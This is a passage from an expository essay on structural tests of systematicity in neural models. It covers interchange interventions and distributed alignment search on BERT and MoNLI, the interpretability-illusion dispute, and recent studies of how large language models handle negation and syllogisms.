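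| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexrel and negation | 67 | 100 | 86 |
| Lexrel | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Premise word | 88 | 96 | 88 |

When they replaced the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to ordinary, unrotated numbers, IIA fell to between 47 and 51 per cent.

The cliques left open whether the swapped part contains only the final answer. If it did, swaps between a negated and an unnegated example would give the wrong label, and IIA would be about 50 per cent. IIA at layer 9 is perfect, so BERT must still be able to combine what the swap brings in with the target's own negation.

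But the swap may transfer something other than a relation. Geiger and colleagues looked for the identity of the premise word by learning a second rotation within the part that seemed to store lexrel. Swapping this smaller part gave an IIA of 98 per cent. They concluded that the apparent representation of lexical entailment was a "data structure" containing the identities of the two words.

A lookup table could pass an interchange intervention test that uses only familiar words. Suppose that BERT carries the pair "pug" and "dog" in its CLS vector, and that a later layer looks up the label for that pair with or without "not". Swapping the pair into a negated sentence makes the later layer look up that pair with "not". If the table has that entry, the label is the one INFER predicts. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent on familiar words therefore doesn't rule out memorisation,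 which the held-out words were meant to do.

DAS can separate a relation from the things it relates. Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm that works out whether each pair matches had an IIA of up to 100 per cent. One that stores the first object never exceeded 55 per cent, and the first object could not be recovered from the part of the network that stored whether the first pair matched. The contrast with MoNLI is evidence that the MoNLI result is not simply due to DAS always finding word identities.

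All these scores come from the same swaps that Geiger and colleagues used to learn the rotations. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space means setting 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters, and MoNLI has only 2,678 examples, so some of the agreement could be overfitting. The 98 per cent score that counts against a representation of the relation could also be partly due to overfitting.

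### Training the structure in

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, used interchange intervention training on the hardest fair split of MQNLI. Their variable was the relation between the two predicates, for example between "happily kicks every rock" and "kicks some large rock". They assigned it to the vector at the premise's verb in one of BERT's layers, and trained the network to give correct labels both on ordinary examples and when that vector was swapped in from another example.

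When the variable was in layer 6 or later, BERT reached nearly 100 per cent on both accuracy and IIA, compared with 88.5 per cent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on this split. BERT's design therefore allows it to solve the task in roughly the way the composition tree does, even if ordinary training doesn't reliably produce that solution.

For comparison, Geiger and colleagues trained another BERT on extra examples made by moving predicates from one sentence pair to another and relabelling the result. This applied the same kind of recombination, but only to the model's inputs. Its accuracy was also near perfect, but its IIA was very low, so accuracy on this data could not distinguish the two models.

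The low IIA is limited evidence against the second model, because the extra examples didn't require it to store the relation above the premise's verb, and it may have stored it elsewhere. The comparison shows that equally accurate models don't necessarily have the same structure in the same place.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS allows only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without one, nearly any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem concerns swaps between states that actual inputs produce, and has five assumptions:

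- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always have different vectors in every layer;
- in every layer, some vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

MoNLI illustrates why this is possible. If each example has its own layer 9 vector, a function can map each vector to coordinates whose first entry is that example's lexrel, as a lookup table would. After a swap, the reverse function has to turn a new combination of coordinates into a vector for BERT. We can define it to return any vector that makes BERT output the label INFER predicts. Every swap then succeeds, even though the function has computed the relation and BERT has contributed almost nothing.

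Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most complex map gave an untrained network an IIA of over 80 per cent. They then used the Pythia language models on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, such as "Juana" after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, a complex enough map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

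One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The linear map's IIA on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as we would expect if the map were tracking something the model had learned. Non-linear maps are also harder to trust because, if a vector contains the word relation and the negation separately, a non-linear map can combine them into the answer before the network does. A rotation can't do this because it can't multiply the two together.

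The restriction to linear maps is only reasonable if networks store variables linearly, which is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues find the linear assumption intuitively plausible given their own results but say they can't justify it formally. Even their linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that these maps, too, may have partly learned the task.

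Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. Building it requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and nothing guarantees that a map learned from some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, IIA on the test set was low, but the same kind of map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models. Testing on new examples is therefore not enough if they contain the same words as the training examples.

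Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem about powerful probes. It doesn't directly affect the cliques, because Geiger and colleagues swapped whole vectors there and didn't learn a map.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Rotations can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that simply copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is:

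output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The number reaches the output through *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows what happens when the network processes 1 and we replace some of its internal state with values from the run on 5.

| Part swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
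|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping the mixture works as well as swapping *h*₃, although neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ normally carries the number to the output. The runs differ in *h*₁, and the swap transfers that difference to *h*₂, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a researcher who found the mixture with DAS might believe that the network used it.

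Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using another version of the task with names. DAS learned a single direction in the feed-forward part of one layer, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. It also learned one in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

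| Part swapped | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction, without its ineffective component | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction, without its ineffective component | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The ineffective component is the part of the direction that the next set of weights cancels out, like *h*₁ in the small network. If the model uses the direction, removing this component should make little difference. That was true in the residual stream, but in the feed-forward part removing it eliminated most of the effect. Swapping one direction in the feed-forward part also had a large effect when swapping everything there had almost none, which is suspicious.

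Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks spread information across units, and argue that the test for illusions would reject even *h*₃. When they remove the ineffective component of *h*₃ and repeat the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on not rescaling the remaining vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it would strengthen their point, but the output is then 5. The mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. In this network the test flags both directions or neither, so we can't tell from this example whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would make the mixture play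 the role of *h*₃. They think this is less plausible in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix different components.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, so Wu and colleagues treat a swap that changes 4.2 per cent of its answers as a null result. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference for it without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. The dispute is about how to interpret the results, since Wu and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the experiment, with an IIA of 4 per cent in the feed-forward part and 70 per cent in the residual stream.

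The risk of an illusion is probably smaller for BERT, because the MoNLI experiments swapped the vectors that each layer passes to the next. These vectors resemble the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think illusions are less likely. Their argument still shows why a successful swap of part of a vector is weaker evidence than it appears: the swap may put the network in a state, such as (3, 2, 1), that it never enters by itself.

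### Several explanations for one network

Even without these problems, more than one algorithm can pass a structural test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs, *p* and *q*, is true. A network could compute it as "*p* or *q*, but not both", or as "*p* without *q*, or *q* without *p*". These algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

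In a network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the units, all with an IIA of 100 per cent. Both algorithms had at least one perfect alignment. They repeated the search on networks with between two and five units per layer, and fewer than 2 per cent of these networks had exactly one perfect alignment. The median number of perfect alignments grew from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest.

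These networks may be unusually easy to match with an explanation. Apart from random noise, "exclusive or" has only four inputs, which gives 16 ordered pairs for testing each variable, compared with about 7 million for MoNLI. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They acknowledge that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

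More swaps help only if they separate the candidate explanations, and no swap within MoNLI separates INFER from the rival that compares how general two words are. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, favouring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one either.

They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Whether this is good enough depends on the question. We can call an NLI model systematic without knowing which explanation is correct if every explanation that fits it combines separate states by general rules, but not if one of them is a table of word pairs.

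### Are swaps just more behavioural tests?

One could object that structural evaluation repeats the problem it was supposed to solve, because researchers judge each swap by the output label and can try only finitely many swaps. A network might agree with INFER on every swap tested and disagree on the next one, just as a model might pass every ordinary test and fail on a new sentence. Adding a deeper kind of test would not solve this, because it too could cover only finitely many cases.

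The objection is right that swaps provide inductive evidence. There are exceptions, such as networks small enough for researchers to try every swap or follow every weight, but BERT isn't one of them. Swaps still add evidence, because they test the network in states that no ordinary input produces.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in their 2022 paper. Another small network for "*p* and *q*" computes:

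*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*

*h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1, and is right on all four inputs, so no behavioural test can find a fault. Combining *h*₁ from the run on (1, 0) with *h*₂ from the run on (0, 1) gives the hidden state (0.45, 0.5), which none of the four inputs produces. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false", while an algorithm that stores *p* in one place and *q* in the other would output "true". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, giving an IIA of 81.25 per cent. One step of interchange intervention training raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing the network's outputs on the four unmodified inputs.

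The failure is evidence against the algorithm only under this alignment. A general linear map could recover *p* and *q* exactly from the two hidden numbers, and with that map every swap would succeed. But every swapped state would then be one that an ordinary input produces, so the swaps would no longer test anything new. This is another reason to fix the alignment, or at least the permitted kinds of alignment, before running the test.

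In the earlier odds calculation, a successful swap is stronger evidence of systematicity the less likely an unsystematic model is to pass. Requiring swaps to succeed should lower that probability for a model that stores a label for each sentence. A flexible alignment raises it again, because the search can find a match that does not come from the network.

The states that make swaps informative are unusual, and the dispute over dormant pathways suggests a problem with this: a network's response to an unusual state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Swapping complete vectors reduces the problem because the network has produced each vector itself, but the combination of a swapped vector with the rest of the target's state can still be new.

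### From a variable to a general rule

A high IIA also doesn't show that the network uses a variable systematically. The clearest evidence comes from an image task in the same 2022 paper. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data leave out certain digits at each of those three positions. A network that has learned to recognise a 2 at the bottom left should also recognise one at the top right, even though no 2 appears there in training.

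Geiger and colleagues used an algorithm with one variable for the digit at each position, and compared three kinds of training. The table gives accuracy and IIA as percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| With swaps at the same position | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
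| With swaps within and between positions | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |

The network in the second row had almost perfect IIA on the training data, so it stored each digit in the intended place and used it as the algorithm does, but it still got nearly every test example wrong. Training with swaps between positions improved test accuracy, presumably because it taught the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly required that a word be treated the same way wherever it appears.

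Vegner and colleagues warn that finding interpretable components does not prove systematic processing. In MoNLI, for example, a variable for lexrel that works for "plants" and "flowers" might not work for words that BERT never saw under "not" in fine-tuning. To claim representational systematicity, researchers need to include new combinations in their swaps, for the same reason that they need them in behavioural tests.

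A structural test is also limited to the algorithms that someone has thought of. DAS can test whether BERT compares how general two words are, or whether it carries a pair of words to a later lookup, but researchers have to propose these hypotheses themselves. Geiger and colleagues found the word identities in MoNLI only because they looked for them.

### Safeguards

Structural evidence still has some value despite these objections, which suggest how to make it harder to get by accident. The alignment map should be no more flexible than the evidence about the network justifies, which for now usually means a linear map. Researchers can also check how much the map can memorise. Sutter and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arora and colleagues that adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction.

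It also helps to run the same search on an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues did this for their task with pairs of objects, DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it became more successful as they made the hidden layers much larger than the 16-number input. A baseline from a small network is therefore a poor guide to BERT, which needs its own. A high score on random weights is a clear warning about the trained network's score, but subtracting it would be an imperfect correction because training may change how easy a network is to match.

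Researchers should score an alignment on different swaps from those they used to learn it. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores its alignments on held-out swaps, and Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for learning a direction from one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. The experiment with names showed that the held-out swaps should involve new words as well as new sentences.

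Finally, an IIA means little without the scores of rival algorithms. On the task with pairs of objects, the best algorithm scored 100 per cent and the one that stored the first object stayed close to 50, so the comparison clearly favours the view that the model stores a relation. On MoNLI, the scores at layer 9 were 100 and 96 per cent, which gives little basis for deciding whether the model stores a relation or a word.

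The DAS result for MoNLI has two of these safeguards, since Geiger and colleagues used a linear map and tested rival algorithms. But they scored the map on the same swaps they trained it on, and they ran their check with untrained networks on the other task. The clique analysis has no learned map to check, but Geiger and colleagues selected the examples after seeing which swaps worked. A stricter test would be to specify in advance which examples should belong together, for instance all those with certain words, and then run swaps on new sentences with those words.

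## Does the argument hold for large language models?

Geiger and colleagues could hold words out of MoNLI's negated training pairs because they chose the fine-tuning data. Large language models are usually not fine-tuned for NLI. They answer questions in a prompt, sometimes after a few worked examples, and rely on what they learned from an enormous body of text. Developers often keep this text secret, so outside researchers can't check whether it included a particular combination of words, or even the test itself.

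BERT partly had this problem, but its pretraining text had no NLI labels. Newer models may have trained on web pages that contain whole NLI datasets, including the labels. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* that the pretraining data of the models they studied may have included MNLI. Hupkes and colleagues offer a checklist for recording how test data differ from training data, which includes an option for differences that are only assumed.

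This makes it hard to say how strong the evidence from a pass is. If nobody knows what the model was trained on, an unsystematic model's chance of passing might be 0.05 or 0.9. In the earlier odds calculation, a pass would raise the probability that the model is systematic from 25 per cent to 86 per cent if that chance were 0.05, but only to 26 per cent if it were 0.9.

Failures may be more informative in large language models, because a model trained on much of the text on the internet has almost certainly seen many examples of "not".

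Researchers can create new test items by combining familiar words in new ways or by using invented words. The main word lists that Doan and colleagues used give 1,500 simple events, such as a named person visiting a place. Three different events, each affirmed or denied, can be listed in about 27 billion ways, so a model is unlikely to have seen any given list. But with either method, the items can still follow a pattern that the model has seen. The classical syllogism has only 256 forms, and a model that had memorised which ones are valid could judge a syllogism about "blargs" and "zimons" by recognising its form.

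### Recent scores

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with invented words. Some models judged validity perfectly. On average, models were 10.8 points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as large as 46.9 for weaker ones.

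Belief may not explain all of that gap. The dataset groups conclusions that contain invented words with the unbelievable ones, so a valid syllogism about blargs apparently counts as a conflict. By the paper's counts, these items are about half of the conflicts. A weak model that simply tended to judge syllogisms with unfamiliar words invalid would also seem biased by its beliefs. A 2026 competition avoided this problem by using 960 syllogisms balanced for validity and believability. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that Qwen 3 4B, a small model, had limited ability and was strongly influenced by content.

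Results on negation are just as uneven. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated sets of rules, translated them into English and told models how to interpret "not". The interpretation matters for rules such as "Ann comes if Ben does not" and "Ben comes if Ann does not". Under one interpretation, it is undefined whether either comes. Two frontier models scored 100 per cent on the main test set, while the strongest open model scored between 59 and 74 per cent, depending on the interpretation. All the open models were sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half of the cases where order made no logical difference.

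Memorisation can't plausibly explain a perfect score on newly generated rules. A simple shortcut might explain it, just as counting negative words could have solved part of MQNLI, but nobody has identified one here.

A simpler test gave worse results for two commercial models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". Some of these repeats might come from treating the odd question as a typo. But six open models tested in the same way repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the capital should make it easier to exclude.

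Older findings are a poor guide to large language models. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation and that larger models could be worse. Unlike MoNLI, the newer tests don't combine "not" with a relation between two words, so they don't show how current models would do on MoNLI.

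### A circuit for syllogisms

Researchers can run structural tests on a model without having chosen its training data. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small and now old model, with prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it gives "C" a higher probability than "B".

They looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is necessary and sufficient for its performance. The components were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They replaced the second "B" with an unrelated letter, which breaks the argument. They then restored individual internal states from the intact prompt to see which brought back the preference for "C". Early heads pushed the model towards "B", apparently by repeating the first premise. A head in layer 11 suppressed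 the repeated letter, and later heads carried "C" to the end of the prompt.

Performance fell when Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with averages. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads instead, the circuit alone restored the original performance. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with words when the premises were true. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient.

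The circuit may succeed on this prompt without applying a rule of logic. "C" is the only letter that occurs once, so suppressing the repeated middle term gives the right answer whether or not the model uses the word "all". Kim and colleagues themselves contrast the mechanism with the systematic use of abstract inference rules. They tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism and found it necessary and sufficient for the four on which the model was at least 60 per cent accurate. The model's accuracy on the worst form was 4 per cent.

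### Matching events and comparing negations

Doan and colleagues tested an explicit algorithm for negation in NLI, which brought their work closer to the MoNLI experiments. Their prompts contain one or three statements and a claim, and the model answers "T" (true), "F" (false) or "U" (unknown). Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, while "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

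Let *m* be 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Let *a* and *c* be the polarities of the statement and the claim, each 1 if affirmative and −1 if negated. The algorithm computes:

*r* = *m* × *a* × *c*

The answer is "true" if *r* is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. With three statements, the algorithm adds their values of *r*, assuming that at most one statement matches the claim.

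Three of seven open-weight models scored above 85 per cent on all the behavioural tests. Doan and colleagues had enough computing power to examine two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9 per cent of the time when the prompt contained three statements. Adding or removing "not" in the matching statement changed the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant statement.

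For each variable, they then used DAS to learn a 64-dimensional part of the model's internal vector. They learned these parts from 700 events and tested them on 150 others, though the same names and verbs appeared in both sets.

Doan and colleagues' controls address a weakness of the MoNLI cliques, where a swap might have transferred the source's answer. In one control, only the statement is negated in the target and only the claim is negated in the source, so the answer to both is "false". If the swap transfers only the claim's polarity, the target has two negations and its answer should become "true", but if the swap transfers the source's answer, the result stays "false". They ran several such controls for each variable and reported the lowest score, so success on the easier ones could not hide a failure. The table gives these scores as IIA in per cent, at the best layer for each position.

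| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer position | Qwen3-8B, answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the statement (*a*) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim (*c*) | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Whether the polarities agree (*a* × *c*) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match (*m*) | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

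The separate polarities are easier to find at the end of the claim than at the answer position, while their product can be found at both positions. This fits a model that compares the polarities first and then uses only the result. But the highest scores are the hardest to interpret, because when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is "true". These swaps therefore can't distinguish a representation of agreement from one of the final answer.

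To separate the two, Doan and colleagues started with a target whose events don't match, so its answer is "unknown". They swapped in *m* from a source with matching events and the agreement from another source whose answer was also "unknown". In Qwen3-8B, the two swaps together produced the predicted "true" in 98.5 per cent of cases and the predicted "false" in 92.3 per cent. Either swap alone produced the predicted answer in at most 2.8 per cent of cases.

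The two parts clearly interact, but a further test casts doubt on whether the second one stores agreement in a general form. The researchers took the agreement value from a source with non-matching events and put it into a target with matching ones. When the source and target values differed, the answer reversed as predicted in 99.9 per cent of cases. When they were the same, the answer should not have changed, but in Qwen3-8B it stayed the same in only 11.0 per cent of cases at the end of the claim and 0.1 per cent at the answer position. Testing only the reversals would have made the variable seem to transfer almost perfectly.

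Doan and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to compare polarities when the events don't match, so it may compute their agreement only when needed, or store it differently. They also had not used this kind of swap when learning which part to replace, so a better search might find a more general representation. The evidence so far supports a mechanism for matching events, but doesn't show that agreement has the same internal form in every context.

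### Did the mechanism hold on new content?

Doan and colleagues learned all these parts from sentences with "did not", then tested them unchanged on other forms, including "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to". For matching events, swapping the agreement between a sentence with "did not" and one with another form gave the predicted answer at least 98.3 per cent of the time. This is impressive for "failed to", which contains no negation word. But because agreement and the answer coincide for matching events, the result may show only that the model stores its answer in the same place for every form.

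They also used 620 examples from MNLI, in 155 groups of four that cover every combination of negated and affirmative sentences. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2 per cent of the examples correctly but got all four right in only 54.8 per cent of the groups. At the answer position, swapping the agreement gave exactly the predicted label 81.6 per cent of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 83.2 per cent when it should have reversed. Changing a non-match into a match worked less well, at 63.9 per cent.

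Doan and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if the models saw MNLI in pretraining, because they ask which internal variables control the answer. That is right for their question, but evidence of systematicity would still require combinations the models have not seen.

The algorithm covers only a small part of NLI. It treats "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" as different events and outputs "unknown", even though the first makes the second false. It also has no variable like lexrel, so it can't label the pair about plants and flowers.

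### Wrong answers from models that respond to negation

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right continuation in only 45 to 58 per cent of cases, but adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent.

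The second measure is much easier to satisfy, because a shift of any size counts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran an intervention in which, from a chosen layer onwards, attention heads could take information only from the current token and the first one, which carries no content. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best layer in each model, but they suggest that later heads were overriding a partly correct computation.

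Yoon and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In Gemma 3 12B, inserting a negation changed the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average change brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. This is some evidence that "not" makes a similar contribution in different sentences, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. But Yoon and colleagues measured this only when the model had given a suitable alternative answer, and the model repeated its original answer in more than half of all cases.

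The two studies reach different conclusions about what happens next. Zhou and colleagues think models mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and to a lesser extent suppress the original concept. Yoon and colleagues think models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative of the same type, without using the original answer to work out what to exclude. The tasks differ, and both mechanisms could exist in one model. Only the first mechanism resembles composing "not" with the meaning of what follows it.

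A mismatch between a model's answers and what probes find in its internal vectors is weaker evidence. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested older, fairly small models on inferences such as whether a red car is a red vehicle (it is) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (it isn't). Probes predicted the right label from the vectors better than chance, but the models' answers were poor. Five of the 12 models had an F1 score of 33.33, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced set. The researchers note that their probes don't show whether the models use this information.

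### Reusable internal parts

If a model combines representations by general rules, we might expect it to have parts that work in many contexts. Vegner and colleagues discuss two candidates. One is binding vectors, which Feng and Steinhardt found in sufficiently large models. These vectors link entities that belong together in a text, so they could help a model keep track of who did what to whom. But the experiments used verbs whose subject and object can't change places, so they didn't test pairs like "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

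The other candidate is the function vector. Todd and colleagues gave models several examples of a task, such as producing antonyms, and identified the attention heads with the most influence on performance. A function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

*v* = *ā*₁ + *ā*₂ + … + *ā*ₙ

Adding *v* to an internal vector *h* while the model processes a new prompt can make it perform the task without any examples.

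Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried this for finding the negation word in a sentence and for finding its scope. They used GPT-J 6B and the newer Qwen3-4B, and tested only sentences that a model had handled correctly after ten examples. Function vectors and a related kind of vector reproduced the right answer in about 80 to 90 per cent of these sentences for the negation word, but in only 0 to 50 per cent for scope.

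Scope determines whether "not" reverses an inference, so the failure is in the more important half of the task. The failure might also be due to the output format, since the model often had to produce several words. With ten examples and no intervention, Qwen3-4B scored 76.0 per cent when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 32.6 per cent when it had to give only the last word, and zero when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. If a model had a general grasp of scope and could apply it in any format, its scores should not vary so much.

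Vegner and colleagues' warning about interpretable components applies even to a perfect function vector. Such a vector can start a procedure in a new context, but that procedure might still be a collection of shortcuts rather than a rule.

### Who can run the tests

Swapping internal states requires access to them. Yoon and colleagues could record answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but they ran their interventions on four open-weight models. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access to, can run structural tests on it. Everyone else can still write new sentences, vary the wording and check the answers for consistency.

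Results from open models don't necessarily apply to closed ones. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B suppresses the repeated term at about the same point in the prompt as GPT-2 Medium, while two small Qwen models do so at the last token. If small open models differ in this way, a closed model that gives the same answers may differ too.

Even when a model's weights are public, researchers often can't tell whether it saw their test sentences in training, because many developers don't release the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data for OLMo, so researchers can search the training text for their test sentences and also examine the internal states that produce the answers. Yoon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both included a version of OLMo in their behavioural tests.
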